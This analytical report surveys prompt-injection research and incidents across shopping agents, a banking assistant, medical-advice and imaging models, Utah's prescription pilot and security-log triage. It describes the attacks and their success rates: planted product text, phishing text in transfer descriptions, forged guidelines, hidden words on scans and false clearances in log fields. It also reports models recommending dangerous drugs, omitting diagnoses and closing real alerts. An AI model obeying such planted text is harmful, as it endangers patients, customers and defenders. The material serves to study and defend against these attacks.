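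Roughly speaking, the customer's device creates a digital signature by combining a secret key with the exact contents of the cart. The merchant then checks the signature against the contents using the customer's public key. The check succeeds only if the secret key's holder signed those contents, so it fails if anyone has since raised the price by even a penny.

This prevents a dishonest merchant from altering the order afterwards and lets the two sides settle disputes about what the customer approved. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for secure sign-in, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents' purchases need verifiable human authorisation and limits of this sort. His main concern is how a merchant can tell who is behind an agent's order.

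But the check's three inputs don't include why the shoes are in the cart. Suppose two customers each sign for the same pair at the same price. One customer's agent compared the options fairly, and the other's followed a planted instruction. Both signatures are valid, and better cryptography could not tell them apart.

In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta demonstrated the problem in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping system that followed the protocol, with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it ranked sensible products first. When they put an injection in one product's description, that product came first in all ten trials.

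Ten trials of one request on one model cannot establish a general rate, and the experiment measured ranking, not sales. The customer still had to accept the suggestion, review the cart and sign. In six of the ten trials, the top product plainly contradicted the customer's wishes, for example on brand. An alert customer might have noticed this, and ordinary software might have detected it by comparing the cart with a brand or price limit in the intent mandate. The other four trials are harder cases because the promoted shoes partly fitted the request. The customer would have been approving something reasonable, with no way of knowing that a seller had chosen it.

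In a second experiment, the user was the attacker and tried to obtain other customers' data. The system exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt to fetch it in three more. Typically, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else and did not verify it again. This looks more like a flaw in the test system's access control than in signed payments. A conventional web shop ties each customer's records to the login, so a user cannot get another customer's records by claiming to be that customer. Debi and colleagues therefore recommend that software outside the model check every request for sensitive data.

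How much this matters in practice depends on adoption. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026, though some rival protocols were already processing payments. The same problem applies to those protocols, since any scheme that signs an agent's final choice does not protect the process of making it.

### The two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

An injection can also make a banking assistant act against a customer's interests without interfering with a payment. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, published by the security company Blue41 in April 2026, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the company's work with bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They found that a stranger could influence the answers that the assistant in bunq's app gave about a customer's account by sending that customer €0.02.

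When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, the software put the sender's payment description into the model's context with the other records. In the demonstration, the injected text made the assistant show the customer a phishing message that looked like the bank's own demand to reconfirm the account. The message could mention real transactions because the assistant had just read them.

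bunq already had filters in place. They recognised a crude injection with high confidence but missed one that resembled ordinary transaction text. Vissers and Van hamme conclude that the danger lay in how the application combined the text with other data, which a filter that inspects a description in isolation cannot see. They discussed several remedies with the bank, including giving the assistant fewer descriptions to read and restricting the links it can show. The two companies then confirmed that bunq's changes had closed the hole.

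The security firm wrote this account of its own work for a client, and such firms have an interest in showing that the problem is serious. It describes a controlled demonstration and mentions no customer who lost money. A real thief would also have needed the customer to ask the assistant a suitable question, believe the answer and hand over something useful, such as a login. The thief would then have had to get past any other checks protecting the money.

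Still, the demonstration undermines banks' longstanding advice to distrust outside messages and go to the official app, because the false message appeared in that app. The case is also relevant to decisions about other people, since a model that reviews flagged transfers may read the same description field, and in a money-laundering case the suspect may have filled it in.

### Shopping agents and unvetted access

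Banks have started to object to agents that they do not control. In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank jointly published principles for AI shopping. They warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Their examples included agents that ask for card details and type them straight into websites, and agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want merchants and banks to know when a transaction involves an agent, and more openness about how agents choose.

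Reuters does not list prompt injection among the risks. The closest risk it lists is customers' fear that an agent will buy the wrong thing or lose their money to a scam, and an injection could cause either. The banks also have commercial reasons to speak up, since an agent that chooses how to pay may choose a competitor's service. Pizzolato (2026) observed in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies and financial start-ups were already moving ahead without the banks.

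Shopping through AI agents was growing quickly from a low base. Reuters reported that the British retailer John Lewis said in September that the share of searches coming from AI agents had risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier. Most people still want to make the final decision themselves. Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* reports that one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

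A month later, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), drawing on an Axios investigation, reported that major US banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, violating the bank's terms of service.

Letting an unvetted agent log in to a bank account is not itself prompt injection, but it creates a condition that an attack needs. A customer may choose an agent just to download statements for a budget. If the same agent also reads email and web pages, text in an email may take control of it, and the attacker can then do whatever the password allows. The bank did not choose the model, cannot see what else it has been reading and receives what looks like a valid login. Adding an injection filter to the bank's own assistant will not prevent this.

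### Do the existing controls already contain the losses?

Banks have long assumed that some customers lie and that thieves get into some accounts. They limit the size of payments, score each one for signs of fraud and can sometimes get the money back. These controls do not depend on a language model's judgement, so prompt injection may be one more way to attempt a fraud that banks already know how to handle.

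Conventional payment controls can do a lot to limit plain theft. A daily limit of £500 still applies when an injection has fooled the agent. A conventional fraud model may stop a large transfer to a new payee at three in the morning, whether a person or an agent requested it. Every attempt to make Zhou and colleagues' banking assistant pay an attacker failed, which is consistent with such controls working, but a cautious model or a weak attack could explain the result just as easily.

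The controls work less well against the attacks that succeeded most often. When a planted review changes which product an agent buys, the agent still pays a real shop a normal price with the customer's own card, so a fraud model has no unusual payment to detect. The amount is within the limit because the customer meant to spend it. The two-cent transfer to a bunq customer would pass any limit a bank could set. A fraud check might still catch the theft that followed, but by then the customer has given away the login.

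Agents may also make fraud harder to spot. A fraud-scoring model learns a customer's normal behaviour from past activity, and unvetted agents mix automated activity into that record. A bank that blocks everything that seems automated will annoy many honest customers, but if it tolerates automated logins, a hijacked agent is harder to notice. Mastercard, which sells services in this market, reports that most financial institutions expect fraud to rise significantly as agents do more of the buying.

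Reversing a payment depends on someone noticing the loss while the money can still be recovered. A shopper can return the wrong shoes, but a blockchain payment is usually final, and Mao and colleagues describe protocols through which agents already make such payments without a person approving each one. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, says that fraud in person-to-person payments from ordinary accounts has exposed gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main US law on electronic payments, and that agents may expose more. Whether the bank or the customer should bear such a loss is a legal question, but reimbursement only shifts the loss between them and does not reduce it.

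Payment controls help least when an institution is making decisions about others, such as loan applicants. An £80,000 loan to a bakery is an ordinary payment to a verified customer, and it goes through because the bank has approved it. If an injection improved the bakery's risk grade, the first sign will be missed repayments, and the default will look like any other small business failing. A low ceiling on automatic approval is a good idea because it limits the loss on each loan, but every applicant who discovers a weakness in the workflow can exploit it.

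If an injection causes the model to clear a suspicious transfer during a money-laundering review, there is no loss to reverse and no customer will complain. The sender and the recipient both get what they wanted, and the bank earns its fee. The victims of the original crime don't know that the bank reviewed the payment.

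## Diagnosis and treatment advice

An attack on a medical system needs someone who gains from a wrong answer and can also get text in front of the model. Many people meet only one of these conditions. Most patients, for example, want the right diagnosis.

### Who could gain from a wrong answer

A patient who wants a particular drug, such as an opioid, can type instructions directly into a clinic's chatbot. Because a pharmacy will not dispense drugs based on a chat, persuading the model helps the patient only if the software issues prescriptions or drafts them for a clinician to sign. Patients can also lie about their pain, which works on human doctors too and requires no knowledge of AI.

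*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might exploit manipulated models. A clinic that owns a scanner, for instance, earns money from unnecessary scans. Companies that sell medical products probably have the best combination of motive and access, because they want other providers' patients to get their products and already publish leaflets, web pages and studies that clinical software may retrieve. If text planted in those materials leads the model to recommend one suitable blood-pressure drug over another, nobody has an obvious reason to complain.

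Someone might falsify a medical record to support an insurance claim or hide a missed diagnosis. A false entry misleads both people and software, whereas an injection could mislead only the software and leave the entries that people read unchanged. A clinician might still notice that the software's output contradicts those entries.

The last kind of attacker is an outsider who has compromised some of the software. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, besides malicious insiders, attackers could include cybercriminals, blackmailers and political actors engaged in cyber warfare. *Why Trust Your Agent?*, a 2026 paper on AI workflows in healthcare, notes that injection can follow from older attacks such as tampering with a database. But an intruder who can rewrite a hospital's records could change a dose directly,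 so injection is most useful to one with partial access, who can add a free-text note, for example, but cannot alter a prescription.

### What clinical models read

Goh and colleagues describe three uses of language models in clinics: scribes that write up consultations, triage tools in emergency departments and documentation systems connected to patients' records. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, add record summaries, instructions for patients and checks on medication safety. Many of these systems also retrieve guidelines or journal articles. There seems to be no public count of how many hospitals use each kind.

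Clinicians copy old notes into new ones, and hospitals import letters from other hospitals, so a planted sentence could end up in a note signed by a doctor who never wrote it. Clusmann and colleagues describe scans that also reach hospitals from outside practices, on often unprotected discs or through shared servers. A model that interprets a scan will also read any words on it.

### Rewritten patient messages

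*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested how models respond when someone alters a patient's messages on the way to the model. The study used 12 scenarios, with patients ranging from a person with diabetes to a pregnant woman with nausea, and three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Each model ran each scenario three times with an injection and three times without, which gave 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

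Every dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. The model then recommended a treatment, the patient asked about its safety, and the model gave follow-up advice. In the attacked dialogues, software added the attacker's text to the request for treatment. In seven scenarios this text used the patient's circumstances to make a product seem appropriate, and in the other five it cited invented studies or guidelines.

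An attack counted as successful if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, which happened in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%). The recommendation persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 (69.4%).

| What the attacker promoted | Recommended at turn 4 | Still recommended at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng (five scenarios) | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone, an opioid, for coughs and minor pain (four) | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
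| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy (two) | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Meperidine, with an antidepressant that makes it dangerous (one) | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

All six failures involved Claude 3 Haiku, which refused thalidomide every time. It also dropped bad advice more often than the other models. At the sixth turn, it repeated the advice in 14 of 36 dialogues, compared with 30 for GPT-4o mini and 31 for the Gemini model.

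The ginseng scenarios slightly inflate the attack's success rate, since ginseng seems harmless and some evidence supports it. Without them, the rate is 57 of 63, or 90%. In the opioid scenarios, some of the 18 cases of persistence in the table would probably have occurred without an attack, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate follow-up advice in 10 of 36 control dialogues.

#### A mislabelled headline figure

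The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios, but that label appears to be wrong. Each scenario was run three times on each of three models, giving nine attacked dialogues. Lee and colleagues classify five scenarios as extremely harmful and four as highly harmful, so there should be 45 and 36 dialogues respectively. However, they report 33 successes out of 36 for extreme harm and 42 out of 45 for high harm, which reverses the two totals.

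The six failures confirm this, since three were refusals of thalidomide, an extreme-harm scenario, and the other three came from two high-harm scenarios about coughs. The correct figures are therefore 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extreme harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm. The error changes nothing important, but *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) repeats it by citing the 91.7%. The controls have a smaller inconsistency, with four unsafe recommendations in the overall count but only one in the breakdown by type of scenario.

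#### The follow-up on larger models

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on the flagship models of the time. The attack succeeded in all five attacked runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the other run, Claude began to follow the injected text and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the control runs.

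This suggests that larger models were not safe, but it is weak evidence of how unsafe they were, because five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of only about 50%. All three models now have successors.

Lee and colleagues imagined malicious code in the patient's browser, perhaps in an extension, that adds hidden instructions to the first message. Such code can often also change what the patient sees. In that case, the attacker could display false advice without manipulating the model, and even a model that resisted every injection would not protect the patient.

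Injection would still save such an attacker some work, because the model generates fluent advice suited to the patient, and arguments for it when the patient asks questions. In the successful runs on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, traces of the injected text appeared in all four of the model's turns. But the practical remedy is in the browser, so the follow-up is more useful for testing whether models follow injected instructions than for predicting a new kind of crime.

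The same reservation applies, less strongly, to the main experiment. The injected text arrived inside the patient's own message with no label showing that it came from someone else, whereas a planted web page would be marked as outside material. No patient or clinician took part, so the success rates describe what the models wrote and do not show whether anyone would have taken thalidomide, which most patients could not obtain without a prescription.

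### Altered instructions

An attacker who controls a medical app has an even better position, because the app writes the standing instructions that the model receives before any message from the user. Yang, Jin and colleagues tested this with about 200 real discharge notes from an American hospital. They asked models to advise on treatment, tests and a COVID-19 vaccine, first with ordinary instructions and then with malicious ones. These are the shares of patients for whom two OpenAI models made each recommendation:

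| Recommendation | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-4, altered | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 100% | 4% | 88% | 6% |
| A dangerous pair of drugs | 0.5% | 81% | 1% | 61% |
| CT scan | 49% | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| MRI scan | 25% | 89% | 30% | 94% |

Both models date from the spring of 2024, so the exact numbers are out of date, and the design of the attack matters more. Developers train models to put the deployer's instructions first. In this attack, the attacker wrote those instructions, so even a model that prioritized its sources of instructions perfectly would have obeyed. Better resistance to injection therefore does not help much against a dishonest or hijacked app, except where the model refuses to give harmful medical advice regardless of who requests it. Yang, Jin and colleagues recommend making all instructions visible to users, which would let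 a hospital inspect them before buying the app.

Even without an attack, the models' recommendations varied widely. One recommended the vaccine to 8% of the patients and another to all of them, and the models gave plausible medical reasons for withholding it. A clinic therefore could not conclude that someone had tampered with an app just because it rarely recommended the vaccine.

### Planted guidelines and notes

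Most outsiders cannot change a patient's messages or an app's instructions, but they may be able to get a document into the material a model retrieves. The MPIB benchmark by Lee, Jang and Choi covers both this route and direct injection. A grading model scored each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as severe. The table gives the results for five of the 13 models they tested, without added defences. The last two had extra medical training.

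| Model | Severe harm, direct injection | Severe harm, planted document | Moderate or severe harm, planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 66% | 8% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 38% | 59% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67% | 27% | 56% |
| Meditron 70B | 94% | 53% | 81% |

Planted documents still affected more than half of the answers, but the effect was often moderate. For instance, a model might present the evidence misleadingly without recommending a dangerous dose. The direct attacks used exam questions about patients, while the planted documents accompanied questions about research papers, so the difference between the two kinds of attack may come partly from the questions.

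Medical training gave models no obvious protection. Meditron and two other medical models were among the most vulnerable on both routes, although they are older or smaller than most of the others.

All these rates depend heavily on the grading. When the grading model produced an unreadable score for an attacked answer, Lee, Jang and Choi counted the answer as unsafe, and over a quarter of the scores were unreadable. For planted documents, two other grading models agreed with the first in only 75% to 79% of cases on whether harm was severe. Two clinicians who scored 300 answers agreed with each other 97% of the time, which shows that the scale is usable but does not validate the automatic scores. Every test of planted documents began with the document already in the model's context, so the rates don't account for how hard it is for an attacker to get the document retrieved.

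#### Would a second opinion help?

Hospitals often ask several specialists to discuss a difficult case, and researchers have built AI systems that imitate this. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (October 2026) tested whether discussion protects such systems from prompt injection. At the end of each patient's record, they added one passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they used, two gave the model an instruction and six used persuasion, such as citing an expert consensus.

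The success rate is the share of correctly answered exam questions on which the system switched to the attacker's answer. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly recent open model, attacks succeeded in 29% of cases against a single model, 27% against one team of agents and 22% against another. With the older Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded more often against the first team (61%) than against the single model (52%).

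Every agent read the same planted passage, so most of them made the same mistake and outvoted the rest. In the Llama team, the share of records in which most agents agreed on a wrong answer rose from about a fifth before the attack to almost two thirds after it. A human panel would catch more errors if its members had examined the patient separately.

Picking the target wrong answer at random probably made the attacker's job harder, because such an answer is sometimes absurd. A seller would promote a drug that plausibly fits the patient.

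Sakib and colleagues took the cases where a model had followed the planted passage and asked the same model separately whether the patient's findings supported that passage. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases. Kawada and Kellis found a similar inconsistency in logic puzzles. Sakib and colleagues used their result to design a defence that separates a record's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from its judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. The defence removes any judgement that the findings do not support, and the system then decides again.

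The defence cut the attack success rate on exam questions to between 4% and 7%. It worked less well on free-text recommendations from MPIB, where 12% to 20% of the answers were still harmful. It also relies on the findings being true, so an attacker who can forge a blood test result, and not just an opinion about it, can supply the check with false evidence.

### Diseases left out and drugs slipped in

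Omissions can be harder to notice than wrong advice, because a summary that leaves out a disease gives its reader nothing to question. In November 2026, Hauke and colleagues tested whether text planted in 50 real discharge letters and on 19 medical images could make the open model Gemma 3 27B omit what was wrong with the patient. In their example, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one offered general reassurance and did not mention the cancer.

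Two physicians who assessed a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the omissions. They may have seen only the answers, as the experiment's automated judge did, whereas a doctor in practice could check the source. A doctor who asked for a summary of a discharge letter and received a paragraph of reassurance with no diagnosis might well open the letter. An attacker who removed only one of five diseases would be harder to catch, and automation bias may make a busy doctor less likely to check.

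The second attack, which was closer to what a seller might want, made the model recommend nifedipine, a common blood-pressure drug that it never recommended for the same patients without an attack. One way of delivering the injection worked for 35 of the 50 letters, but the model often revealed the injection by citing a prescribing note that the reader had never seen. Another way worked for all 50. In those answers, nifedipine appeared as one reasonable option among several, and none of them mentioned an instruction.

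Hauke and colleagues mainly tested a way to detect attacks by translating the model's internal activity into words. A second model flagged at least 90% of the omissions in letters when it read these translations, compared with at most 4% when it read the answers. But it flagged only 14% of cases for the drug attack that had worked on all 50 letters. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most hospitals that rent a commercial model do not have.

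### Words hidden in scans

In the first substantial test on medical images, Clusmann and colleagues tried to make models from 2024 report that cancerous organs were healthy. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasounds, skin photographs and microscope slides. In some versions, they wrote the injected text on the image in tiny or faint letters that a person would easily miss.

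| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in missed cancers, which ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. They prompted a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer, but this had no clear benefit. Adding an instruction to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing successful attacks from 65% to 28%.

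Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers, so no hospital should have relied on them. The study's lasting contribution is showing that words on a scan can override the model's reading of the image. Hauke and colleagues found the same in a newer model, which recommended nifedipine in 18 of 19 image cases under one attack method and in 9 under the other. Two researchers from the oncology study have since helped extend the work to surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026).

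Hiding words in a scan is easier for an attacker than forging the scan convincingly, which takes skill and has to fool a radiologist. But the words do not alter the anatomy, so a radiologist who looks at the scan can still see a tumour. The attack is therefore most dangerous where software decides which scans a person looks at first, or whether a person looks at them at all.

### Agents that prescribe

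There seems to be no published medical test of the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tested agents built on models from late 2025 and early 2026 in several fields, including medicine. When agents were explicitly told to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 67% of cases, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each complied in 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 57% of cases when run in different agent software.

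An explicit instruction resembles an order from a careless or malicious prescriber as much as it resembles a hidden injection. These figures therefore measure how readily the agents disregarded an allergy more than how easily a stranger could plant the instruction. They are still evidence against the hope that a capable model will refuse anything medically absurd. Ordinary prescribing software can prevent this error without a model by checking a drug against the patient's list of allergies and blocking it if the patient is allergic to it.

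### Utah's prescription pilot

Published security tests of medical AI that patients use are rare. The best-documented case involves Doctronic, a New York company. Around the start of 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

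In January, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported the results in March. The researchers gave the chatbot false regulatory updates, which got it to triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, describe methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and state that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. Mindgard said it reported the flaws to Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that request as well.

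This direct injection changed the answers in the researchers' own session but did not produce a prescription or affect other users. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, argued that a malicious user might still influence a refill recommendation or a medical summary. The summary is probably the more realistic route for an attack on Doctronic's national service, where a physician reviews prescriptions and may read a note the AI wrote.

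Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the Utah version gets the name of the drug from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed and checks doses against outside databases. It cannot alter a dose or renew a controlled drug such as OxyContin. He said a researcher might persuade the chatbot to promise a prescription, but the rest of the software would not issue it. Utah's AI office said it had known about such risks beforehand and had designed the pilot with several layers of safeguards, including physician review.

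If Pavelle's description is accurate, the most alarming results from the public chatbot could not carry over to the Utah system, because the drug, the dose and the permitted list all come from sources that a patient cannot write to. The drugs on the list would also attract few addicts; Pavelle doubted that there was a large black market for statins. But the description comes from the company, and nobody outside it seems to have published a test of the Utah system. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

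Physician review is also partly temporary. Physicians check every renewal in the first phase, which covers the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). These physicians work for Doctronic. By July, the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026).

Earlier objections from members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards concerned the drugs themselves, including the risk of bleeding from blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, proposed that the system ask patients about signs of bleeding before each renewal of these drugs and refer anyone who reports one to a physician. A patient can avoid the referral by falsely answering no, so prompt injection would give them little additional advantage.

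The office also made a recommendation that could matter more for injection, which was to encourage patients to let Doctronic retrieve their full medical records. The pilot can work from a pharmacy dispensing record, which lists the drugs a patient has received. This record may show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped it, and it does not reliably include recent laboratory results. Using full records would probably make renewals safer, but they also contain letters and notes written elsewhere. If a language model reads these, text from people other than the patient could influence the decision. In the memorandum, the office weighed the clinical value of the records against patients' access to treatment but did not discuss this risk.

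## Security alerts and access requests

Security teams use language models to help decide whether activity on a company's systems is an attack, and help-desk software can use them to handle requests for access. Both decisions matter to intruders, who can stay undetected if an attack is missed or get in if a request is wrongly approved.

### What the model does with an alert

Companies log most of what happens on their computers, including logins, web requests and the programs people start. Detection software searches these logs for suspicious patterns and sends alerts, most of which are false alarms, to a team of analysts in a security operations centre. A team often receives thousands of alerts a day and typically has one to five minutes for each, according to *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

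The first step is triage, in which an analyst decides whether to close an alert or pass it on for a fuller investigation. A language model can do this by labelling the alert harmless or malicious. It can also summarise an incident and recommend a response, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. In the system Zhao and colleagues propose, the model writes its label in a format that automated response software can use directly.

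Triage is the step an intruder would most like to influence because a closed alert may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out. By then, other software has already discarded nearly all other events. In a simulation of a technology company with 200 employees, described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), conventional detectors reduced about 420,000 logged events a day to 85 alerts for the AI model to judge.

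### Evidence the intruder writes

An intruder can get text in front of a model that reads security logs just by attacking, whereas a loan applicant has to submit a business plan to get text in front of a bank's model. The logs record text the intruder chooses, including the web address requested from a server, the browser name sent with the request, and the username entered in a login attempt, even if the login fails.

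Pandey and Bhujang (2026) argue in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that this makes logs different from the web pages and documents in most research on indirect injection. An attacker who plants text in a web page has to hope that the victim's software will retrieve it, whereas a security team stores hostile requests on purpose. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to excuse it. The team cannot just hide the visitor's text from the model, because the same fields often contain evidence of the attack. For example, an attempt to break into a database through a web form may be visible only in what the visitor typed.

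Intruders can write only part of a log, because the server adds the time, the network address the connection came from and whether the request succeeded. Logging software can also shorten planted text or leave it out of what the model reads. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, Seymour traced which visitor-written fields survive a real company's pipeline and reach the agents that read the logs.

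### Pandey and Bhujang's experiment

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang tested how text planted in security logs affects a model's labels, summaries and recommended responses. They generated log entries from templates, including entries for break-in attempts, password guessing and network scans. In each malicious entry, they added text to one field whose contents come from the visitor. GPT-4o mini then analysed the entries one at a time.

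They used four kinds of planted text:

- plain commands to ignore the instructions and call the entry harmless;
- false claims of authority, as if a security manager had already cleared the activity;
- imitations of trusted output, such as a forged end of the log followed by a verdict;
- commands dressed up to look like encoded data.

They also compared four levels of defence. The first had no protection. The second marked each field as untrusted data and told the model so. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth used the marking without the filter and restricted the model's output to a few prepared answers. The four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three jobs make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

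Plain commands never changed a label, and they misled at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. The fake encoded commands failed in every condition. The other two kinds did much better. These are the shares of malicious entries on which they succeeded:

| Planted text and job | No defence | Fields marked | Marked and filtered | Marked, prepared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority: label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
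| False authority: summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority: recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated output: label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated output: summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated output: recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

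#### Which defence was strongest

Averaged over all four kinds of text and all three jobs, attacks succeeded in 26.6% of cases with no defence, 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with prepared answers. Pandey and Bhujang therefore call prepared answers the strongest defence. But half of the results in these averages come from the two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, which an informed attacker would avoid. For the two kinds in the table, attacks succeeded on average in 50.5% of cases with no defence, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with prepared answers. The filter and prepared answers were therefore about equally good against an attacker who knew which kinds of text worked, and neither was good enough to rely on.

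Prepared answers limit what the model can write, but only after the planted text has influenced it. A model misled by a false clearance can still pick "harmless" from a list.

#### Misleading summaries

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. With no defence, imitated output corrupted 96% of them, but the researchers counted none that explicitly labelled the entry harmless. Instead, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring tool that looked for unexpected "harmless" labels would have missed nearly all of these summaries. The researchers may have undercounted, though, because the one corrupted summary the paper quotes does call the entry harmless.

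An analyst with a few minutes per alert may read only the summary, so a summary that omits the attack can help an intruder as much as a false label would.

#### How much the results apply to real teams

The study used synthetic logs and tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Real logs contain shortened fields and formatting quirks that could help or hinder an attacker. GPT-4o mini also saw only one entry at a time, whereas a real analyst, or an agent that can search the logs, would see other traces of the same intrusion. However, the attacker had only one try at each entry and could not learn from failures.

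None of the 48 conditions measured how often the model missed attacks when there was no planted text. It would probably miss few, because it never called an entry harmless when the planted text was a plain or fake encoded command. But those commands might have made the model more suspicious.

The experiment also showed how quickly such results go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program to imitate a model, with success rates based on earlier research. It predicted that plain commands would change 92% of labels with no defence, but the real figure was zero.

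### Tests on newer models

Newer models understand security incidents better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 70% on questions about how attackers avoid detection, while two leading models from 2024 scored below 55%. Tests of whether newer models also resist planted text show mixed results.

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and a combination of input filters, stricter instructions and output checks reduced that to 8.4%. The 83.4% average covers attempts to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information and take over the model's output, so it does not measure how often an intruder could get an alert closed.

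#### False explanations that worked on Gemini 4

In November 2026, Canale published the most recent of these tests, which used Google's Gemini 4 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models judged alerts from the simulated company and closed those they considered harmless. Both models read text that an intruder could have written, but planted commands made almost no difference, causing the smaller model to close one alert and Gemini 4 to close none.

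Canale then ran an adaptive test, in which another language model played the attacker and revised its text after seeing how the system responded. The attacker could write only in fields that a real intruder would control, such as the file path of a program or the justification for an action, and it learned only whether the alert had been closed. The most successful texts gave the activity an innocent explanation, such as an authorised repair or a routine health check, and contained no commands.

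| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Others closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Others closed after all attempts | 56% (up to eight) | 17% (up to four) |

Gemini 4's 17% is four cases out of 24, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 37%. An intruder seldom finds out whether an analyst's software has closed an alert, which would make it hard to improve the injected text by trial and error. That would reduce the risk to the smaller model, where repeated attempts more than doubled the attack's success rate, but not to Gemini 4, whose failures all came on the first attempt.

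The successful explanations resemble the false claims about the current situation that most often got past the removal filter in *Beyond Instruction Override*. Canale had told the models to treat every field as data, but that does not help when the data is false.

#### Phishing pages

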